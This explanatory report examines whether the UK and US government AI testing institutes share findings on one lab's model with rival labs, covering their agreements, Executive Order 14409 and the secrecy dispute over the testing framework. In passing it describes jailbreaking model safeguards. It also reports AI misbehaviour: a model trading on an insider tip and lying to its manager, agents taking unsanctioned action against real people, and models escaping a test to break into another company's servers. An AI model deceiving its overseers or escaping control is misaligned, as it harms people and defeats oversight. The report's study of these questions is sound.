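# Whether government AI testing institutes pass findings from one lab's model to other labs

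## What are the two institutes, and what would passing on a finding mean?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The institutes check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also attack its safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Both do much of this before the public can use the model, which is called pre-deployment testing.

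The companies that build these models (developers, or labs) compete with one another, and several of them give unreleased models to the same two institutes. The testers therefore see things that no single lab sees. If they find a trick that gets past one company's safeguards, they may suspect that it also works on a competitor's model, while the competitor doesn't know about it. Agreements, law and government policy determine whether the testers may warn the competitor. It is harder to establish whether they have ever done so, because both institutes leave much of what they find unpublished.

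### UK AISI

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the British government announced in April 2023. That November the taskforce became a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

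Developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily. The institute wrote in 2024 that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to collaborate on safety evaluations. It has since signed a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and it describes its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, as part of wider memoranda of understanding with the British government. These are written agreements on how two parties will cooperate, usually without legal force. Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

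UK AISI's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "a supplementary layer of oversight" and said it does not aim to certify any system as safe. A British tester who finds something alarming can tell the developer and colleagues in government, but cannot block the model's release.

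The founding paper also noted that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, and suggested that the institute "could act as a trusted intermediary". It promised that the institute would "appropriately" share findings with private companies, among others. This was a statement of intent by a government that has since left office. It binds no company, and the word "appropriately" leaves the terms of sharing almost entirely open.

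### CAISI

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would turn it into CAISI, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would remain part of the agency. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (NIST home page), after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). This report uses "CAISI" for all three.

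Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The institute was to receive major new models from each company before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when CAISI also disclosed that it had renegotiated the older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

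Like its British counterpart, CAISI is not a regulator. NIST lists CAISI's tasks as testing, guidelines, help with voluntary standards, and coordination with other agencies, none of which gives it the power to license a model, fine a company or delay a release. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, pointed out that much of the government's testing depends on the cooperation of the companies being tested. Under these arrangements, a lab that disliked how an institute handled its secrets could stop sending it models.

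In November 2024 CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members run joint risk assessments, and evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the taskforce. What CAISI learns about a lab's model can therefore reach other agencies, though NIST's announcements don't specify how much detail each one receives.

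### How a pre-deployment test runs

UK AISI described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before it became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American procedure is probably broadly similar, since NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes among its releases.

Launch dates leave little time, so the testers write their tests, scoring rules and a draft report before the model arrives. They give each company and each test exercise its own code name, and they restrict information to named groups of staff who need it. This protects the developer, but it also means that a colleague who works on a rival's model may not know about a finding. So a cross-lab warning (a message telling one developer about a finding on another's model) would need someone who can see information about both models.

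The developer then grants access. UK AISI wants the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to be able to switch off the other safeguards and give the model extra training. It wants this access because a model's refusals can hide what it can do, and an outsider may later find a way around them. CAISI reports that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The company's specialists also talk to the testers and may share internal results.

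Probing then proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If these find something worrying, staff spend another week or two devising new attacks and drawing out the model's abilities by hand. A big jump in ability or a serious finding leads to several weeks of work by outside and in-house experts, sometimes including studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. UK AISI called these tiers an ideal that it was still working towards.

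To interpret the scores, the testers also sometimes run their automated tests on models that are already public. For many flaws, an institute could therefore try the same attack on a rival lab's public model to check whether it shares the weakness.

The developer receives the results before release, though not always in full. UK AISI wants to keep parts of its method private, and at the time of writing it was still working out how to disclose findings with national security implications, even to the model's developer. The developer decides whether to change anything, for example by training the model against a particular attack or tightening a filter. The institute does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. Testing can continue after the launch.

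### What testers can find

In this report, a finding is anything an institute learns by testing a model. Findings differ considerably in how useful they would be to a rival lab and in how much they would reveal about the company whose model was tested.

One kind of finding is a flaw in a model's safeguards. The AI Safety Institute reported that in early work with the firm Faculty AI, British testers got past language models' safeguards at once with basic prompting, while more sophisticated jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) took a couple of hours. A rival would badly want to know about a jailbreak that exploits something most models have in common, but would have little use for one that exploits a quirk in a single company's filter. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every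 leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. That makes shared flaws plausible, but every model could have a gap without any two having the same one. A description precise enough to help a rival might also expose confidential information about the first company's model, since Anthropic and OpenAI gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

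Findings about dangerous abilities are different. When British researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A lab can usually discover such an ability by testing its own model, but a warning might also reveal how capable a competitor's unreleased model is, which the lab could not find out by itself. I expect labs to guard this kind of finding most closely, although an ability nobody had thought to test for would be worth hearing about.

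ँ

Harmful behaviour means the model itself does something its makers would not want. In a demonstration for the 2023 summit, Apollo Research, a British safety group, had a language model play a stock trader and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. Whether a rival company should worry about such a result depends on its cause, which testers may not know. If the cause is a common training method, other companies' models could behave the same way.

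The last kind is a fault in the test setup, for example a supposedly sealed test network with a live connection to the internet. The AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that during one of its own routine cyber tests, AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls such an event a control incident if agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It calls the event a near-miss if it stops short of that but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Any lab that runs similar tests would want to know about a weak setup, and sharing that finding need not reveal much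 about the model.

### How a finding could reach another lab

There are five routes, and the sections that follow use them to sort the evidence.

1. A private cross-lab warning. An official tells one lab about something the testers found on another lab's model. This can be quick and detailed, and outsiders might never hear of it.
2. An anonymised notice to all labs. The institute leaves out the developer's name and sends everyone the same message. With so few labs at the frontier, the recipients might guess the name anyway.
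3. Publication. UK AISI aims to publish a selection of its results and holds back proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. Publication reaches every lab, and attackers too. On the American side, the June 2026 executive order bears on this route, as a later section explains.
4. Shared testing tools. UK AISI opened Inspect, its testing software, to companies, academics and governments in May 2024, as announced in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. A lab can then run a test and find the flaw in its own model, without learning anything about a competitor's.
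5. Another government body. British findings feed into work with "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and American ones can reach the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. Officials there could in turn speak to a lab.

Labs can also warn each other without any institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority. The channel complicates the evidence, because a lab that knows about a rival's flaw may have heard of it from the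 rival rather than from an institute.

### Three questions

Whether the institutes pass on findings involves three questions. The first is whether the agreements, the law and government policy allow an official to tell one lab what testers found in another's model. The second is whether officials have done this, by which route and in how much detail. The third is whether they should, given that a warning might protect the public but the institute might lose its access as a result.

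Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Officials may have a power they never use, or may pass on a hint that no written agreement mentions. A published document can show fairly well what is permitted, but the only sign of what happened in practice may be a news report that relies on unnamed officials. Outsiders cannot check some of this, because a private warning that went as planned would leave no public trace.

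## What do the American testing agreements say about other labs?

Whether an American official may warn a rival lab about a finding depends first on what CAISI promised the five companies that have signed agreements with it. The agreements do not appear to be public, so most of the evidence comes from NIST's press releases. Those releases never mention telling one lab about another lab's model. A few phrases in them do bear on the question, and one, from May 2026, can be read in more than one way.

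### The 2024 memoranda

OpenAI and Anthropic signed separate memoranda of understanding, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024. The announcement covered access to new models and joint research on evaluating models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the two companies feedback "on potential safety improvements to their models".

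That last promise most naturally means that OpenAI would hear about OpenAI's models and Anthropic about Anthropic's. The wording could, at a stretch, also allow CAISI to tell both companies what it had learned from either, but that would have been the most surprising part of the announcement, and NIST would very likely have stated it explicitly. The memoranda may not mention feedback. NIST described it as something the institute "plans to provide", in a different paragraph from the one on what the memoranda do.

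One lab is more likely to benefit from tests on another through the research. NIST wrote that evaluations under the agreements would further its own work on AI, and part of that work is guidance for the whole industry. A lesson from one lab's model could reach a rival as general advice that doesn't name the company. Guidance takes a long time to write, though, so it would be of little use against a jailbreak that is already circulating.

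Company executives welcomed the agreements without discussing confidentiality. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the collaboration strengthened the company's ability to "identify and mitigate risks", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it was important for this kind of testing to happen at the national level, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

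FedScoop also noted that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and had passed the results to the American institute. The American institute therefore had these results two months before it announced its own memorandum with Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed the exchange in a blog post, which suggests that it did not object. But the results went from one government to another, and neither competes with Anthropic.

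### The renegotiation

By September 2025 the Trump administration had directed CAISI, in its policy plan *America's AI Action Plan*, to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cited this task when it announced that both companies had made security improvements after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. One of the systems was ChatGPT Agent, which a later section covers. NIST did not describe the flaws and sent readers to blog posts on the companies' own websites. An agreement that let each company control what the public learns about its model would explain this, but so would ordinary courtesy.

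According to NIST's May 2026 release, the later renegotiation was meant to reflect the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The two agreements are therefore still memoranda, and the 2024 release describes versions that the parties have since replaced. NIST did not give the date of the renegotiation or describe the changes.

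The reasons NIST gave could have led to terms that allow either more or less sharing. A flaw shared by several labs is a risk to the private sector, so an institute ordered to protect that sector has a reason to ask for the freedom to warn them all. But the new agreements also put CAISI's work in a national security setting, where officials usually tell outsiders less. Without the new wording, outsiders can't tell which consideration had more influence, or whether the negotiators discussed warnings to other labs at all.

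### The May 2026 agreements

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and "targeted research" on capabilities and security. They also support testing in classified environments, and NIST said they are flexible enough to allow a quick response as AI advances. That flexibility might let CAISI use findings in new ways without a new agreement, or it might only let CAISI add new kinds of test.

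In the 2024 announcement, "feedback" meant what the institute would tell OpenAI and Anthropic. In the 2026 announcement, it means comments that evaluators from across government give through the TRAINS Taskforce. The closest the 2026 announcement comes to promising the labs feedback is a sentence that begins "These agreements support information-sharing, driving voluntary product improvements". The sentence also gives a second aim, which is for the government to understand what AI can do and the state of international competition in AI. NIST did not specify who shares information with whom.

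The plainest reading of the agreements is that CAISI and a developer exchange information about that developer's own model. A company can fix a product only if it knows what is wrong, and the improvements are voluntary because CAISI cannot order them. The improvements that NIST announced in September 2025 were made this way.

The sentence also covers sharing within government. NIST lists the government's understanding as a purpose, then describes how evaluators from other agencies take part in the tests. This could matter to rival labs, because each agency that learns of a finding could pass it on. But an official who learns of a flaw through a classified test generally cannot describe it to a company employee who lacks clearance unless someone declassifies the finding first.

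The sentence less clearly covers sharing among developers, though it can be read to include it. If testers found a jailbreak in Google's model and described it to xAI, which then fixed its own model, that would be a voluntary product improvement, and the sentence does not limit improvements to the model that CAISI tested. NIST also describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and for developing best practice. Best practice based on tests at five companies would spread lessons among them, at least in general form.

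NIST mentions nobody outside the government and the developer itself as taking part in the tests or receiving results, which suggests that the agreements don't let it pass findings to other labs. Letting NIST share findings with competitors would be a large concession for a company, and it would be odd for NIST only to hint at it, although companies that had agreed might prefer that. NIST's announcements contain nothing like the "trusted intermediary" in UK AISI's founding paper.

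The sentence in the press release is good evidence that CAISI tells developers about their own models and other agencies what it finds. But a press release of a few paragraphs leaves out most of what an agreement contains, so the sentence is very weak evidence for or against CAISI being allowed to tell a competitor.

### The missing announcement

Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link to the announcement led to an error page on Monday 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's own site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters.

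In June, Axios reported in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* that CAISI was told to take the announcement down shortly after it went up, according to a person familiar with the matter. The White House was working out its executive order on AI at the time. The eventual order gave CAISI no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about that.

Reuters confirmed that the page was missing, but the report of the instruction rests on one unnamed source. Axios did not report who gave the instruction or what they disliked about the announcement. Neither outlet reported that the agreements had ended, and the timing suggests a quarrel over who would run AI policy more than a dispute with the companies. A copy from the day the release appeared preserves its wording, including the sentence on information-sharing, but the government took the release down within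 a week, which makes it a weaker guide to current policy.

### More than 40 evaluations, mostly unseen

In the same release, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. People often misreport this as the number CAISI had published. Some of the models were still unreleased at the time, so CAISI could hardly have published reports on all of them.

NIST's figure of "more than 40 such evaluations" follows a sentence that covers tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so it is not a count of pre-deployment tests alone. NIST did not break the figure down by company or model, so several evaluations could concern the same system, and outsiders cannot tell how many labs it covers.

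CAISI has published some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Axios noted. But DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so CAISI could test them without the company's cooperation. That evaluation is therefore no guide to what CAISI may publish about an American lab that shares an unreleased model under an agreement.

Even this limited publication appears to have stopped. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. If CAISI publishes nothing,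 a rival lab has to rely on a private warning, another lab or its own tests.

### Is the text of any agreement public?

Neither CAISI nor any of the five companies appears to have released the text of a testing agreement. By contrast, the full text of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI Opportunities* is public.

In the United States, the usual way to get an unpublished government document is a request under the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, made four such requests about AI oversight to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) includes the letters as attachments. The group asked for the government's new framework for reviewing models before release, which the June executive order had called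 for. It also asked for the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and for the participants and legal basis of both schemes. It did not ask for CAISI's agreements or write to NIST, so even a full answer would probably not have included the agreements.

The case gives some idea of how a request for the agreements might fare. By 1 September none of the four bodies had produced any records, and the group sued. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had shown the framework to selected AI companies but not to the public or Congress, even though it was not classified. A White House official had told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information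 on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents in November. Officials who withhold a framework they wrote themselves may be at least as reluctant to release agreements with companies, which could object that the terms are confidential business information.

Even the legal form of the three newest agreements is uncertain. The updated OpenAI and Anthropic documents are memoranda, but NIST calls the other three simply "agreements". CAISI also uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are contracts for joint research between federal laboratories and outside organisations. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on private data, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The form matters because an official who broke a confidentiality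 promise in a memorandum would mainly risk the company's goodwill, while breaking one in a contract could also bring a legal claim.

The OpenMined project is about evaluating AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. Methods like these might eventually let CAISI try one attack on several labs' models while each lab kept its model confidential. They would not determine whether CAISI may tell one lab how another's model performed.

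Even without the texts, it is fairly safe to infer that the terms may differ between companies, because CAISI negotiated with them at different times and the first two have their own memoranda. Microsoft, for example, may have accepted something that Anthropic refused. The agreements also very likely contain some promise of confidentiality, since it is hard to imagine a company's lawyers letting CAISI have a model with its safeguards removed without that promise.

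The scope of the promise is much less clear. Confidentiality terms commonly protect what a company hands over, such as the model itself or the design of its filters. A jailbreak that CAISI's own staff invent is a harder case, because they did the work but needed the access the company gave them. The agreements might treat the jailbreak as the company's secret, or as the government's to use as it likes. They might also let CAISI describe it to other labs without naming the company, or make an exception for emergencies. The announcements don't rule out any of these.

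CAISI could also ask the first lab for permission to share each finding, and the lab might well agree if it had already fixed the flaw. That would not need a special clause, so even the full text of the agreements might not show how often findings reach other labs.

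## How did the 2026 executive order change who can see American findings?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order created a second route by which the government could test unreleased models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The commerce secretary has a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the text doesn't mention CAISI.

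Findings about hacking may therefore reach officials who never signed CAISI's agreements and who work under different rules. One clause of the order comes closer to allowing a warning to other labs than anything in NIST's announcements, although another clause provides for the labs' confidentiality.

### The testing scheme in the order

Section 3(a) of the order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and break in. By the same date, they had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say on that threshold, after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who runs a White House office on cybersecurity.

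The second task, in section 3(b), was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

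Section 3(c) also bars agencies from treating any of this as authority for a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers stay out or the agencies define covered models narrowly.

Section 3 concerns only hacking. If CAISI finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or deceives its users, section 3 does not apply, and CAISI's agreements with the labs presumably still apply. So for most of CAISI's work, the order neither allows nor forbids warning a rival lab.

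### Sharing and secrecy a few lines apart

Section 3(a) directs the agencies to build the test and set the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not specify whose assessments go to whom, and the clause can be read in at least three ways.

On the narrowest reading, each developer learns how its own model scored. Testing normally works this way, but this reading hardly explains why the clause mentions "researchers", since most researchers have no model of their own. The clause seems to imply that someone other than the tested developer will receive something.

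On a middle reading, the agencies may share general results, such as where the threshold lies or how leading models score as a group. That would explain the mention of researchers and the plural "developers".

The broadest reading would let the NSA show one lab what it measured in another lab's model. This reading is grammatically possible because the clause doesn't tie an assessment to the company that built the model. But it would be a strange way to announce something the labs would care about so much, and the middle reading seems the most natural.

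Section 3(b), by contrast, restricts sharing. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. The 30-day limit applies to the access, and the order sets no end date for confidentiality. The requirements on use may matter as much as those on nondisclosure. An NSA analyst who learned a trick from one lab's unreleased model and tried it on a competitor's might break a restriction on use without disclosing anything.

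The two provisions conflict because the NSA needs access to an unreleased model to measure it, and that access comes with a promise of secrecy. If the promise covers test results as well as the model, the agencies can share little under section 3(a) beyond generalities and each lab's own scores. If it covers only what the company handed over, the government can share the results. The order doesn't settle which applies, or whether CAISI's unpublished agreements cover jailbreaks that its own staff invent.

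The order's wording eases the conflict a little. Its confidentiality requirements apply when a developer gives access to a covered model, but they do not appear in the earlier step, when the developer asks whether its model qualifies. Some testing presumably happens at that earlier step, so an official reading the order very literally could argue that those results have no protection. However, a company's lawyers are unlikely to leave that gap open, and the framework that the agencies later wrote probably closes it.

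Section 3(a) covers "AI models" generally, including those already on sale, so the NSA could test any company's public model without making a promise to anyone. It could then run the same test on another lab's model and tell that lab its own score. That would provide much of the benefit of a cross-lab warning without disclosing a competitor's secrets.

Officials reading the two provisions together would most likely not consider it "appropriate" to break a promise, so section 3(b) would take precedence wherever the two conflict. They could still issue a warning under section 3(a) if the first lab agreed to it, if the warning left out both whose model it concerned and how that model works, or if the model was already public.

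The 2026 executive order may not support the kind of warning a rival lab would most want, because an assessment under section 3(a) measures what a model can do. Telling OpenAI that Google's next model can break into a well-defended network would reveal Google's progress but would not help OpenAI fix anything. A description of how the testers got past the model's safeguards would be much more useful, but it would count as part of the assessment only if the testers had needed to bypass them to measure the model's ability and had written up how they did it. The testing process is also classified, and a detailed result that gives away the test tasks probably would be too.

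Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A lab whose results reached a competitor would need to rely on a signed agreement or some other law, and a lab that nobody had warned could not bring a claim under the order either.

Trump signed a related memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defence and energy secretaries and the heads of the intelligence community and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The service noted that this work could include information sharing and joint testing. A weakness in several labs' defences against theft would fit that description more easily than a jailbreak would.

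### What reporters learned about the August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. What outsiders know of it comes mostly from reporters' unnamed sources.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the government had settled the details of the tests, but the official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The public therefore still did not know who would see the results.

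The next day officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the framework.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on several people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either quality. This definition may be broader than the order's, which depends only on hacking ability. If the government can review a model because of its biological knowledge, for instance, more kinds of findings fall under the framework's secrecy terms, whatever those are.

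During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from across the administration would take part. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to the model. Protect Democracy took this to mean the company's employees, but given the logs and secure storage, government employees seem at least as likely.

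Review by officials from several agencies makes it more likely that someone will see two labs' models and notice a shared flaw. But if only a few people may use a model and each is logged, an official who informally tipped off a rival lab would be fairly easy to identify. Axios' sources did not mention any arrangement for telling one lab about another's results, but they described only parts of the framework, so this is weak evidence that no such arrangement exists.

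Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same model the public will get, but they would find its flaws late, and a rival whose model has the same flaw might hear of it only around the time of the launch.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should restrict an open model after release. Many companies with less advanced systems also appeared likely to fall outside the framework. A developer of open models would probably miss any briefing that officials gave to participants. Yet it particularly needs early warning, because it cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. But the government can test a released open model without promising anyone confidentiality, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's.

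It is also unclear who the "trusted partners" are and whether a foreign government could be one. The next section covers what the White House has asked about British access.

Joining the framework is formally voluntary, but events earlier in the summer may have made refusing look risky. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking both off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting them return, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Protect Democracy wrote in its lawsuit complaint that the Commerce Department had given Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Within about six weeks, before the framework existed,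 officials had dealt closely with models from three competitors. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company might accept looser confidentiality terms than it would otherwise have wanted.

### GOLD EAGLE handles software flaws

The order also called for a clearinghouse that sounds like the missing channel between labs. Section 2(d) told the Treasury to form it with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators, and the White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of security vulnerabilities from many industries and decides which are most urgent.

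Under the order, the clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, not flaws in the AI models that find them. Suppose an AI model finds a hole in a web browser that would let an intruder take over a computer. The clearinghouse checks that the hole is real, keeps different teams from scanning the same code, and coordinates the browser's repair and the distribution of the patch.

Unlike a software vulnerability, a flaw in an AI model cannot be fixed with a patch that a clearinghouse sends round. If CAISI discovers that a certain kind of request gets a chatbot to write malicious code, the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and any other developer with the same weakness has to fix its own model separately. Section 2(d) does not mention jailbreaks, dangerous abilities or models that misbehave.

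The Congressional Research Service described the clearinghouse as a place to centralise information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, a description that could include flaws in models. The order's own wording is narrower, and it is the better guide to what Trump told the agencies to build.

There is some overlap, because labs also run ordinary software. If several labs used the same program to seal off their test networks and someone found a security hole in it, GOLD EAGLE could reasonably tell all of them, because the hole would be a software vulnerability. Faults in test setups are therefore the kind of finding most likely to reach other labs this way. Protect Democracy complained that outsiders cannot tell whether GOLD EAGLE takes in reports of incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI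 models.

The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. GOLD EAGLE's future looks uncertain. Its information-sharing relies on protections in a 2015 law that Congress has let lapse once and has extended only for short periods. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

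### The lawsuit over the framework

If the government has decided how the sharing in section 3(a) fits with the secrecy in section 3(b), its decision is probably in the framework. Protect Democracy's attempt to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act therefore has some importance.

Of the four bodies Protect Democracy had asked, only the Office of the National Cyber Director addressed the substance of its request before the lawsuit. The office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office told the group to deliver its request another way, and the group did so on 25 August.

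When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, it asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the executive order makes only the benchmarking in section 3(a) classified. The order's text supports this, since the word "classified" appears in 3(a) but not in 3(b). In the complaint, the group also said it was not asking for the tests or the threshold.

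An unclassified record can still be exempt from release, so the group's argument about classification would not necessarily have won the case. The group is also an advocate, and calling the scheme a secret regulatory regime is part of its argument. But readers can easily check the dates and the contents of the order.

Others also wanted the framework published. Fortune quoted a critic who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a group of organisations wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

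In a letter that The Information reported in early November, the National Cyber Director's office refused to produce the key documents, despite the government's September agreement with Protect Democracy. As a result, only officials and the companies that have seen the terms know how the government may use or disclose what it learns from a covered model.

### CAISI stops publishing

The same office had a part in telling CAISI to stop publishing, an instruction the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources in the week after Trump signed the order. Gizmodo, relaying the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

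The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the order. The Journal linked the pause to growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials were also competing for authority. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

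The pause has continued for at least three months since the framework was written. It may have become permanent without an announcement, or officials may think they are still implementing the order.

The Journal reported that the instruction covered only public reports, and that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone told CAISI to stop giving developers feedback on their own models, or forbade it to message rival labs privately.

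The Associated Press reported another change in November, in a story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI, so the claim rests on those two people.

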